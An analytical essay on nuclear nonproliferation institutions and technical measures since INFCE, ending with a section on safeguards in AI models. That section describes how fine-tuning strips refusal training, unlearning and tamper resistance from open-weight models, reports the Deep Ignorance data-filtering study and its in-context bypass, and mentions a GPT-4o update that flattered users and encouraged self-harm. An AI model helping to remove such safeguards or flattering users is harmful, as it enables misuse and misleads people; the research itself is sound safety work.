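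The exporters thus got most of what they had failed to negotiate with their customers in the committee, and they got it largely by agreeing among themselves. This was an institutional success, and it probably hindered weapons programmes more than an emergency fuel network would have. But it was the kind of suppliers' arrangement that importing countries had objected to in the 1970s, and the hope at INFCE had been for common rules that both sides would accept.

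### Multinational plants

Governments never built the regional fuel-cycle centres that INFCE had discussed. The IAEA's study of 1975–77 had shown that a shared reprocessing plant would be profitable with uranium at $40 a pound but would lose money at $30. The price fell below $30 (in 1975 dollars) three years after the study finished and then stayed under $15 for almost 25 years. The forecasts that had made reprocessing look urgent had also made shared plants look profitable, so both arguments weakened as the price fell.

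The multinational plants that did exist had mixed records. Thirteen European countries founded Eurochemic in 1959, and it reprocessed fuel at Mol in Belgium from 1966 to 1975. One of its purposes was to teach its members the technology, and it succeeded. Larger national plants then took its business. INFCE warned about this kind of spread of knowledge, although Eurochemic's members had wanted it.

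More alarmingly, multinational ownership did not prevent a leak from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor to the Urenco plant at Almelo. Fischer reports that Khan went home with the plans of the plant and a list of possible suppliers of crucial components. Pakistan then built its own centrifuges. Multinational ownership was not necessarily at fault, since a purely Dutch plant might have leaked just as badly.

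The 2005 group nevertheless thought well of Urenco. Since 1993 the company had designed its plants in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and done its centrifuge research in Germany. A country that left Urenco could keep running the plant on its territory, but would find it hard to make centrifuges for a new one. This division of work is a useful restraint on partner governments, but it would do little to stop an employee with access to the drawings from passing them on.

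Eurodif, the French-led enrichment company, kept the technology in France and had Iran among its original partners. After its reactor programme shrank, Iran could not use its share of the fuel, and it got most of its investment back. Iran later built its own enrichment plants, and its officials have cited the Eurodif affair as a reason not to depend on foreigners. Russia used a similar model for the international enrichment centre it set up at Angarsk in 2007, where the partners own shares but do not receive the technology.

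Urenco and Eurodif were both founded before INFCE, mainly for commercial reasons. They show that multinational enrichment can work, but not that governments will set it up to prevent proliferation.

### The 2005 review and the fuel bank

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, appointed the expert group in June 2004 because he thought the old proposals deserved another look. The group compared the existing system of national plants under safeguards with three other arrangements: suppliers or governments could guarantee services without sharing ownership, countries could convert national plants into shared ones, or they could build new shared plants.

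Its recommendations start with long-term contracts and commercial fuel banks, which require the least of governments, followed by supply guarantees backed by the IAEA. Voluntary conversion and new regional plants come later, and stronger multilateral arrangements might follow if nuclear power expanded greatly.

The group did not expect governments to confine all enrichment and reprocessing to multinational plants soon. Article IV of the NPT recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably give up part of that right only if the same rule bound everyone and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps towards disarmament.

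The 2005 group came close to reversing INFCE's view of the measures' relative value. It called safeguards and export controls the "primary technical barriers" to proliferation and described multilateral arrangements as complementary. This was a reasonable judgement after 25 years in which inspectors had been at work while the multinational schemes had mostly not been put into practice.

The fuel bank got further than any other proposal. The group had considered what form of fuel a bank should hold. Finished fuel assemblies do not suit a general reserve because makers tailor them to one reactor, and the design of fuel pellets also depends on the type of reactor. Enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, stores well and suits any customer, but it is also the easiest form to enrich further for weapons. The group also considered a "virtual" bank made up of promises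 from suppliers, but its fuel would be held in the countries least trusted by worried customers.

The IAEA eventually chose a fuel bank, a physical stock of uranium hexafluoride in Kazakhstan, which had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory. Its Board approved the bank without opposition in December 2010, but several developing countries abstained, and some governments feared that the bank would become a pretext for limiting their right to enrich. The bank opened in 2017. In 2019 it received its stock of about 90 tonnes, enough for one full load of a large light-water reactor. The IAEA owns the stock and can sell from it to a member that cannot obtain fuel otherwise and whose safeguards record is in order.

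The 2005 group had expected that customers for such a guarantee would have to forgo their own enrichment and reprocessing. The Kazakh bank does not require this. Dropping the condition made the bank acceptable to more governments, but it also removed most of the bank's influence over countries that want to enrich uranium. Its stock of a single reactor load is worthwhile insurance for a country with one or two power stations, though very little compared with the needs of the world's more than 400 reactors.

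### Iraq and the search for undeclared plants

In its report for 1980, the IAEA said that its safeguards covered about 98 per cent of the nuclear plants it knew about outside the recognised nuclear-weapon states. Its inspectors concentrated on accounting for material that governments had declared, so, as Fischer points out, they spent most of their effort in West Germany, other Western European countries, Japan and Canada, where most of that material was.

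Iraq exposed the weakness of this approach. It belonged to the NPT, and its declared material was under inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it near the sites they had been visiting. One of its enrichment methods, which separates isotopes with giant magnets, dated from the 1940s. Iraq had also imported components for enrichment plants, mostly from countries in the suppliers' group. Inspections and the suppliers' group, two of the institutions governments relied on most, had therefore missed the programme or unwittingly helped it.

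The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) concluded that finding undeclared plants was probably more important than incremental improvements to safeguards at declared ones. It added that declared plants still needed inspection, because diversion would become attractive again if inspections deteriorated. This conclusion bears on INFCE's ranking because INFCE had asked for better ways to safeguard enrichment, reprocessing and mixed-oxide fuel plants, and accurate measurements in those plants would not have revealed an undeclared factory in Iraq.

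Exporters responded by extending their controls to "dual-use" equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The IAEA began a reform programme known as 93+2, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an optional addition to a state's existing safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must report on its nuclear plans and on relevant activities that involve no nuclear material, and must let inspectors into many more places. According to the National Academies, the aim was to build a picture of a country's whole nuclear programme instead of checking it plant by plant. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for tiny particles of uranium, which may reveal enrichment beyond the level recorded.

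The protocol is voluntary. By the mid-2020s about 140 states had one in force, but some countries with significant nuclear activities, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, did not. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it for two periods, the second ending in 2021, without ratifying it. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that inspectors would depend heavily on intelligence from member governments to know where to look. It considered the most fundamental limit to be how much sovereignty states were willing to give up.

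INFCE's advice to plan for inspectors from the outset had some effect. The IAEA was able to monitor every stage of construction of a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. But the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that material accounting at a plant of that size could reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Nobody could say exactly how much confidence cameras, seals and other methods added.

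### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in 1992. Within months, IAEA inspectors had evidence, partly from their samples, that it was hiding how much plutonium it had produced. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

The inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration almost as soon as they arrived, but enforcement then failed. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the plutonium programme for some years but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The 2005 expert group noted that the Security Council had still taken no action on the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, but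 North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

Safeguards can only give warning. In North Korea's case governments had 13 years of warning but no safe way to act on it, since a war could have devastated South Korea. The 2005 group called North Korea's course "breakout", in which a state acquires sensitive plants as an NPT member, gives three months' notice of withdrawal and then does as it likes with them. North Korea is an imperfect example, because it had acquired most of its nuclear material and equipment before the treaty and its safeguards applied. A country that built everything under inspection could follow the same course with better-tested plants.

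### Iran

Iran has not tested a weapon and remains a party to the NPT. It concealed an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspection. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. The NPT does not forbid enrichment to that level if the material is under safeguards and for peaceful use.

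In June 2025, according to the European Union, Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Most of the work needed to enrich it to weapons grade had also been done. The 2005 group calculated that nine-tenths of that work is complete when uranium reaches just 20 per cent, and that the centrifuges for making one significant quantity would fit into a good-sized conference room.

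Inspectors' measurements had shown how large the stock was, but the inspectors had not been able to stop it growing. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. An agreement reached in Cairo in September was supposed to bring the inspectors back fully, but Iran soon declared it void.

In late August Britain, France and Germany had invoked a clause of the 2015 settlement that allowed them to restore earlier United Nations sanctions, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China disputed the sanctions' legal force. On 20 November the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution asking the agency to report on Iran's compliance with the Security Council resolutions as well as with its safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

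By then inspectors had returned to many of the plants undamaged by the attacks, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that month (IAEA (2025)). They still had no access to the enriched uranium. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) notes that the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, and five months had passed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the stock had probably survived the bombing. Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching uranium because the plants at Natanz and Fordow were too badly damaged, but the agency could not verify this. In February 2026 the agency observed activity at both sites but could not confirm its purpose, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Grossi attended talks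 between Iran and the United States in Geneva that month to advise on verification.

By September 2026 the position was worse. Grossi told the Board, The Jerusalem Post reported, that Iran had given the agency no information about its declared material or plants and no access to them, so the agency was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" there. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with three other Western governments, adds that inspectors had not seen the highly enriched uranium for over a year. They also did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran had declared at Isfahan.

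The NPT's five-yearly review conference, due in New York in April and May 2026, was unlikely to resolve the dispute, because such conferences work by consensus and Iran is a party to the treaty. The second conference, in 1980, ended without an agreed final document, mainly because of a disagreement about disarmament.

Iran's case is evidence against several kinds of remedy. Inspectors counted its stockpile of enriched uranium accurately, but the rules allowed Iran to come very close to weapons-grade material under inspection. The bombing damaged the enrichment plants, and afterwards the inspectors could no longer account for the stockpile. The renewed sanctions did not restore their access to it in the first year. The inspectors were not to blame for a breakdown that followed an attack on the sites they were inspecting, but a safeguards system that depends on the host country's consent was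 always vulnerable to such a breakdown.

### How much credit the institutions deserve

Far fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1980 than many people expected in the 1970s. Pakistan built weapons and tested them in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. South Africa assembled a small arsenal in the 1980s and then dismantled it, which the IAEA later verified. NPT membership grew from 111 states in early 1981 to 189 in 2005.

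Institutional measures were not the only restraint on proliferation. Nuclear power grew much more slowly than INFCE predicted, so fewer countries had a civilian reason to want reprocessing plants. The Office of Technology Assessment also lists export controls, diplomatic commitments and promises by the United States and other nuclear-armed states to protect their allies. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build weapons, but they had both inspectors and American protection, so their restraint does not show which mattered more. Force also played a part. Israel destroyed a safeguarded Iraqi research reactor in 1981, and Iraq's secret programme came to light only after the country's military defeat in 1991.

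There is better evidence that safeguards discouraged governments from using inspected plants to make weapons material. Pakistan and South Africa made theirs in plants that the IAEA did not inspect, and North Korea expelled the inspectors before it reprocessed the spent fuel they had been monitoring. Governments that wanted a bomb had to build in secret, stay outside the treaty or break openly with the agency. Each of these takes time and attracts attention, but none has proved impossible.

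The plutonium store, the spent-fuel stores and the regional centres were never set up, so their history does not refute INFCE's belief that they would have been more effective than technical measures. It does show that INFCE ranked them by what they might achieve once they existed. Each needed the consent of the governments it was meant to restrain. If INFCE had allowed for how seldom governments would consent, it would have had less reason to rank institutional measures above technical ones.

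## Whether later technical work changed the verdict

One technical measure on INFCE's list, lowering the enrichment of research-reactor fuel, later did well. Research reactors supply neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes, and generate no electricity. Many ran on highly enriched uranium, which a weapon-maker can use without enriching it further. American officials had counted the agreement to lower enrichment among their gains from the evaluation. The American programme to convert the reactors began work, by its own account, in 1978, while INFCE was still meeting.

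### Converting research reactors

A reactor needs a certain amount of uranium-235 to run. If its designers cut the enrichment from 93 per cent to just under 20 per cent, they need nearly five times as much total uranium to supply that amount, and conversion is therefore mainly a matter of finding fuel dense enough to fit it all into a core built for the old fuel.

The search for a suitable fuel can take a long time. At the Kyoto University Critical Assembly, a small research and training reactor, the whole effort took about ten years. The university worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that deals with weapons material. According to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), one of the reactor's three cores switched to a standard uranium silicide fuel in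 2024. No suitable fuel existed for the other two, so the partners developed a uranium–molybdenum fuel. A South Korean institute made the alloy powder, and a French company pressed it and clad it in aluminium.

Kyoto brought the number of reactors that the programme had converted or confirmed as shut down to 111. That total probably includes five plants that make medical isotopes, since NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* breaks an earlier figure of 109 into 104 reactors and five such plants. The total also combines conversions with closures. An older IAEA count, in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*, has 71 reactors converted, 28 shut down and 72 still running on highly enriched uranium. On those figures, more than a quarter of the reactors that stopped using the material did so by closing, which is just as effective at ending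 its use but isn't evidence that the new fuel works.

Conversion worked partly because it removes the dangerous material. In 2016 the National Academies compared guarding highly enriched uranium with eliminating it, and called guarding it "by definition impermanent and potentially imperfect". Elimination is harder to complete, but it ends the need to guard the material.

The owner also cannot easily reverse the change. Getting highly enriched uranium from low-enriched fuel requires an enrichment plant, which most countries with a research reactor lack, whereas the operator of a co-processing plant can produce pure plutonium by adjusting the controls. Countries without an enrichment plant would have to go back to one of the few suppliers. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money*, written before 2018, reports that only two reactors outside the United States, one in Belgium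 and one in France, still ran on highly enriched uranium of American origin.

Finally, the users of most reactors lost little by converting. Conversion has been slow where they would have lost a lot, including in the United States. Six high-performance American reactors still needed a new fuel when NNSA planned another four years of test irradiations for it, and Physics Today reported that the last of the six was scheduled to convert in 2032. Kazakhstan was still working with American specialists on fuel for its IGR reactor in early 2026, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026).

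How much this counts against INFCE's verdict depends on whom the programme stops. Its sponsors talk mostly about terrorists, and INFCE already expected technical measures to work against them. Conversion also restrains a government that has a reactor but no enrichment plant. It restrains Japan much less, because Japan can enrich uranium. It would not have stopped India in 1974, because the CIRUS reactor ran on natural uranium and the bomb used plutonium.

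### The 2002 definition

INFCE discussed proliferation resistance at length without a standard definition, which the IAEA supplied in December 2002. The National Nuclear Laboratory's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*, a British position paper, quotes the IAEA as defining it as whatever in a nuclear energy system "impedes the diversion or undeclared production of nuclear material, or misuse of technology" by a state trying to acquire nuclear explosives. The definition excludes theft by others, which falls under physical protection, so designers can no longer count a feature that only stops thieves as resistance to proliferation by states.

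The definition covers two kinds of obstacle. Intrinsic features are part of the design, such as the enrichment of the fuel or the thickness of a wall. Extrinsic measures are actions by states and institutions, such as signing treaties and admitting inspectors. *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Crosscutting Topics* (2022), from the Generation IV International Forum, an international group that studies six types of advanced reactor, describes an intrinsic feature as "likely very difficult or impossible to alter". This fairly describes low-enriched fuel in a country that cannot enrich uranium. However, the operator of a reprocessing plant can change its chemistry, which is just as much part of the design.

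The British laboratory gives no credit for safeguards when it compares designs, although it assumes that inspectors will always be present. This is reasonable for choosing between research projects. But the laboratory also says that a state with sophisticated weapons expertise could, within reason, overcome the difficulties of using material poorly suited to weapons. A comparison that ignores inspection may therefore miss most of the difference between two designs when a government controls them.

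### How the Generation IV method works

The Generation IV forum adapted its three-step method from the risk analysis that engineers use for reactor accidents. Robert Bari of Brookhaven National Laboratory explained the method at a 2011 US National Academies workshop, and the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) summarises his talk.

1. **Challenges.** The analysts describe the adversary's aims, abilities and strategy. A state might divert material, misuse a plant, break openly with its commitments, or copy the technology in a secret one.
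2. **System response.** They divide the nuclear system into its parts, note where the material is, how accessible it is and where inspectors watch it, and trace the paths an adversary could take, including links to secret plants outside the system.
3. **Outcomes.** They judge each path by six measures: technical difficulty, cost, time, the type of fissile material obtained, the probability of detection, and how efficiently inspectors' resources achieve that detection.

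The British laboratory adds that the method places a system in one of five categories on each measure. The forum presents the results as a profile and does not combine them into one score. For a co-processing plant in a country with its own reprocessing engineers, the profile would probably show little added difficulty or time, and perhaps a better chance of detection. American assessors said something similar about co-processing in 1979, but the forum's method requires a separate assessment for each path.

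Accident analysis has a large advantage over this kind of work because engineers can estimate how often a pipe breaks from other pipes, whereas a government chooses its path and may choose one that the analysts left off the list. Bari named the completeness of the scenarios as a gap in the method and said that the comparisons made so far, including one of alternatives to Purex, had produced no simple answers. The conclusion that stood out for him was that "safeguardability", the ease with which inspectors can put a system under effective safeguards, is very important.

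### INPRO and the DUPIC case study

The IAEA started its own project on advanced nuclear systems, INPRO, in 2000. Its method is based on the principle that both intrinsic features and extrinsic measures are essential and that neither is enough alone. Assessors check the state's commitments, such as its NPT membership and safeguards agreement. They rate how attractive the material and technology would be to a weapons programme, and how difficult and detectable a diversion would be. They also check whether every plausible path has several barriers, and consider the cost of the design.

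Nobody had worked out how to apply the fourth requirement, so in 2008 a team led by South Korea, with Canada, China, the United States and the European Commission, tried it on DUPIC, a proposal to reuse spent fuel from light-water reactors in heavy-water reactors. A plant would take the spent fuel apart, turn it to powder by heating and mechanical treatment, and make new fuel from the powder without separating the plutonium. The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project* (2012) sets out the results. The fuel's main properties and their positions on INPRO's scale were as follows.

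| Property of fresh DUPIC fuel | Value | Strength as a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of heavy metal in one bundle | about 18 kg | Weak |
| Radiation at one metre | about 150 millisieverts an hour | Weak |
| Bundles that contain one significant quantity of plutonium | 49 | Moderate |
| Chemical form | Like spent fuel | Strong |

The team judged the fuel acceptably unattractive overall because it resembles the spent fuel it comes from. CIVEX's designers had also aimed to match spent fuel in 1978.

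The team then examined one path in detail, in which an industrialised NPT member with a good record and the IAEA's strongest inspection agreement secretly swaps fresh fuel in a power station's storage pool for dummies. They divided the operation into seven steps, from bringing in the dummies to driving away with the fuel, and listed what would hinder or reveal each one. The state would need cranes and heavy shielded containers, and would have to get past cameras, radiation monitors and inspectors who count the bundles. The team concluded that the diversion would be reasonably difficult and that inspectors could detect it with the methods they already used at such stations.

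The general findings matter more than that judgment. The team wrote that difficulty in handling the material, without safeguards to back it up, would have "a very minor effect" on diversion by a state. In its example, the fuel needs heavy shielding, but the power station has shielded containers because it routinely moves such fuel. The team also decided that adding up barriers was a mistake, because their strength depends on the state's abilities and on how the barriers work together. The test is whether inspectors can meet their detection goals, and with what confidence. Thirty years after INFCE, a technical study had reached much the same conclusion, with a better explanation.

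The favourable result for DUPIC deserves less weight. South Korea was developing the process and led the study. The diversion path in the storage pool is also among the easiest to safeguard, because inspectors there count whole bundles, whereas the plant that makes the fuel handles loose powder. The team assumed that this plant would process 400 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 3,500 kg of plutonium. If measurements there were uncertain by 1 per cent, as the IAEA reported for reprocessing in 1983, a year's error would be about 35 kg, more than four significant quantities. The study listed possible diversions from this plant but analysed them in less depth, and it did not model the secret reprocessing plant that the state would need afterwards.

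Some of the scoring was also generous. On institutional arrangements, the imaginary country got two bad marks out of three, one of them because no other country shared ownership of its plants. The team still passed it because they judged the one good mark to be the most important, and they suggested that INPRO give clearer guidance.

### Whether the assessments help anyone decide

The organisers of the 2011 workshop invited both analysts and policy makers to discuss whether such studies were useful for making policy. They mostly were not yet. According to a National Academies summary of the discussion, officials at places like NNSA and the State Department did not typically base policy on highly technical quantitative analysis. Several participants thought the studies would be more useful if the analysts knew what questions the officials faced.

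William Charlton, a nuclear engineer at Texas A&M University, gave many reasons for the gap. Most methods ignored everything about the adversary except its technical ability, few had been compared with one another, and most had not been used to study technology transfers between countries. A numerical result can also hide the opinions that went into it. NASAP's analysts had dropped their single risk index in 1977 for a similar reason.

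Charlton suggested a way of seeing what was missing. For each path *n* to a weapon, the risk depends on *Lₙ*, how likely a state is to try that path in a given period; *Pₙ*, the chance that it succeeds without timely detection; and *Cₙ*, the consequences if it does. Risk calculations of this type usually multiply the three and add up the paths:

Risk = Σ *Lₙ* × *Pₙ* × *Cₙ*

Proliferation resistance mostly concerns *Pₙ*. Nobody knows how to estimate the other two terms well, and *Lₙ* depends partly on a government's reasons for wanting a bomb. INFCE in effect left *Lₙ* out, because it took the decision to build weapons as given. In NASAP's view, the choice of fuel cycle might influence that decision.

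Christopher Way, a political scientist at Cornell University, told the workshop that a state that wanted weapons strongly enough would find a way to get them, whatever the United States did about fuel-cycle technology. Charlton did not expect any fuel cycle ever to be proliferation-proof. "A state can eventually proliferate", he said, and the question was how long it would need. These were the speakers' own views, and the workshop did not vote on them. Still, the summary gives no reason to think that the engineers had overturned INFCE's verdict.

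James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had already objected to the idea behind the whole effort in *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2009). He borrowed his argument from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote in 1968 that some problems, such as overpopulation, have no technical solution. Acton thought proliferation was another, because it is a political problem and a new reactor or reprocessing plant does not address what the government wants.

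Designers of such systems have an answer to Acton, though they did not write it as a reply. The British laboratory accepts that every fuel cycle carries some risk and that no assessment method is fully objective. It defends the methods as a guide to research and values the arguments experts have while agreeing on the scores. The Generation IV forum wants designers to consider diversion early, when changing a plant is cheap. Neither claims that engineering can replace inspection, so calling resistant technology a "myth" goes too far as a criticism of them. It is a fairer criticism of people who sell a process as resistant and expect governments to worry less about exporting it.

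The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation Implications of New Fuel Cycle Technologies* (2013) describes the same dispute over laser enrichment and pyroprocessing, which reprocesses fuel without the usual acids, and observes that the two sides tended to talk past each other. Supporters said that safeguards could control the risks at a plant, while critics said that a technology's spread was more or less inevitable once companies had commercialised it. Both could be right, since inspectors may monitor a plant well while its engineers' knowledge goes elsewhere, as happened at Urenco. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist on nuclear security, has made the critics' point more generally, saying that a state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant has the know-how to make bomb material if it ever decides to.

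### Fuel just under 20 per cent

The success with research reactors depends on where governments set the threshold between high and low enrichment. The IAEA sets it at 20 per cent, and its significant quantity of uranium-235 is three times as high below that level. Converted reactors often use fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent, a form of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Developers of several small and advanced power reactors also want HALEU because it allows a compact core that runs longer between refuellings.

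In a June 2024 article in *Science*, R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four co-authors challenged the 20 per cent line. They argued that uranium enriched to somewhat less than that could be used in a weapon without further enrichment if a state or group had enough of it. Research reactors hold fairly small amounts, but power reactors would need tonnes. Kemp and his co-authors proposed that governments consider a limit of about 10 to 12 per cent for power-reactor fuel, or protect HALEU much more strictly.

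The threefold change in the significant quantity at exactly 20 per cent enrichment is a convention, because uranium is essentially the same material at 19.9 and 20.1 per cent. The limit is still useful, since suppliers and inspectors can apply it without argument and reactor designers have planned around it. Lowering it for research reactors would also be hard. A core at 10 per cent would need about twice as much uranium as one at 20 per cent, and some reactors have already waited decades for a fuel dense enough to meet the present limit.

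American practice has moved towards more HALEU. NNSA has said it expects use and exports to rise steadily as conversions continue. When it announced the Kyoto conversion in December 2025, it described the reactor as a testing ground for HALEU fuels that would help developers of advanced reactors. NNSA thus presented HALEU both as the safe replacement for bomb fuel and as the fuel of a future power industry. Kemp and his co-authors worried mainly about the large difference in scale between these two uses.

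Even if Kemp and his co-authors are wrong about direct use, a store of HALEU would be a considerable help to a government with a hidden centrifuge plant, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is complete by 20 per cent. For a government without such a plant, the danger depends on whether they are right. In both cases fuel at just under 20 per cent is better than fuel at 93 per cent, so their argument is a reason to be careful about new power reactors but hardly a reason to regret the conversions.

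### When a technical measure can stop a government

Research-reactor conversion restrains some governments because it removes a capability that they can regain only if someone else agrees. Co-processing and spiking leave the plutonium, the chemical plant and the engineers in place. A better comparison from the 1970s is Oak Ridge's scheme for denatured fuel, in which secure centres would have done the sensitive work for client states. Reactor conversion succeeded and Oak Ridge's scheme failed to attract governments, largely because clients had to give up less under conversion. A university can change its fuel and keep its reactor, whereas a country that joined Oak Ridge's scheme would have depended on foreigners for its electricity.

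This also limits how far the success can spread. Any power reactor that burns uranium makes plutonium, so no change of fuel can remove the material from the country altogether. A supplier could take the spent fuel away, but few have been willing to accept it. Where the material must stay, designers can help most by making tampering obvious, for instance by keeping fuel in units that inspectors can count. INFCE was right that such measures have only a limited influence on a determined state, but it would have been more useful to designers if it had distinguished changes the owner can undo alone from changes that need a supplier's help to undo.

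## Safeguards built into AI models and how they have performed

Some developers hand over the whole AI model, so it matters here too whether an owner can undo a protection without help. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers questions and which ones it declines. Anyone who has the weights can keep adjusting them with their own choice of text, which is called fine-tuning.

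An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed-weight model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and let users run it privately, but the developer cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

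Misuse means using a model to help cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some misuse is already common. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

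### Where the protections sit

A developer can add safeguards through the training data, the weights, or the service around a hosted model. Safeguards in the data or weights are model-level and come with every copy of the model, while system-level safeguards are part of the service and stay with the developer.

Data filtering removes hazardous documents before pretraining, so the model never learns from them. In refusal training, which comes after pretraining, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for answers that human raters prefer. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place.

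Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge after pretraining. RMU, a widely used method, fine-tunes the model so that text on a hazardous topic produces random internal activity, while the model processes text on other topics much as before. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the model's internal activity on harmful examples away from its original pattern. Tamper-resistant training aims to prepare the weights so that later fine-tuning either fails to restore harmful behaviour or ruins the model in the process.

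Classifiers are separate programs that read the customer's request, the model's answer or both, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. A company that hosts a model can also check customers' identities, monitor accounts and ban people.

| Protection | Where it sits | What happens to it once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training data | Stays, and has lasted longest in tests |
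| Refusal training | Weights | Stays, but is often easy to reverse |
| Unlearning | Weights | Stays, but has usually failed after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer |
| Tamper-resistant training | Weights | Stays, but has mostly failed in independent tests |
| Classifiers, monitoring and bans | Service | Users can run the model without them |

A "step" here is one adjustment of the weights, usually after the model has processed a small batch of text. Steps are a rough unit because batches differ in size.

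### Deep Ignorance

The worry about biological weapons comes partly from AI developers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it "could not rule out" that its model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. The paper tests whether filtering the training data can keep such knowledge out of an open-weight model, even when someone tries to train it back in.

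The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all with the same design and each on 550 billion tokens, but they filtered the text for some of them. The filter targeted "biothreat proxy" knowledge, meaning facts about subjects such as virology that are related to weapons but harmless enough for research. Another AI model listed key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and the filter flagged any document containing two or more of those terms. The stronger version removed every flagged document, about 8.4 per cent of the main training documents and 9.4 per cent of those in a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared almost half of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

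The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while random guessing would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model judges each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. Circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version.

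Filtering had a much larger advantage when the testers fine-tuned the models on the specialist documents. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training protections withstood. They also stayed protected after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working even though nobody was trying to defeat it. That failure may matter more than it first appears, because many organisations adapt open models for ordinary purposes.

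The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle would be getting good text to train on. Making the harmless research datasets and tests cost over $200,000, so they suggest that an attacker's collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, though nobody has measured how a collection's effect depends on the effort spent making it. The testers in the experiment got their documents for free, and the filter's list of terms came from those same documents. The result therefore leaves out what may be a real attacker's largest cost.

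Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

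How serious this weakness is depends on how hard the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who already has the right paper needs the model less. But a model that can search the web may find the paper itself, and it may help a novice who could not have followed the paper alone. The weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could filter the training data and then give only trusted customers a library of the missing material. This works only as long as the developer controls who can use the model.

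The team also trained the filtered models on hazardous documents that another model had rewritten with false information, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further. This failed, and the models often scored higher on the test, possibly because the false documents still taught them enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

The models in these experiments were weak by 2025 standards. They could not handle images and had not been trained as assistants. They were tested on multiple-choice questions, which are a poor measure of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. The study is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than the alternatives, but it provides little evidence of how long filtering would last in a leading model.

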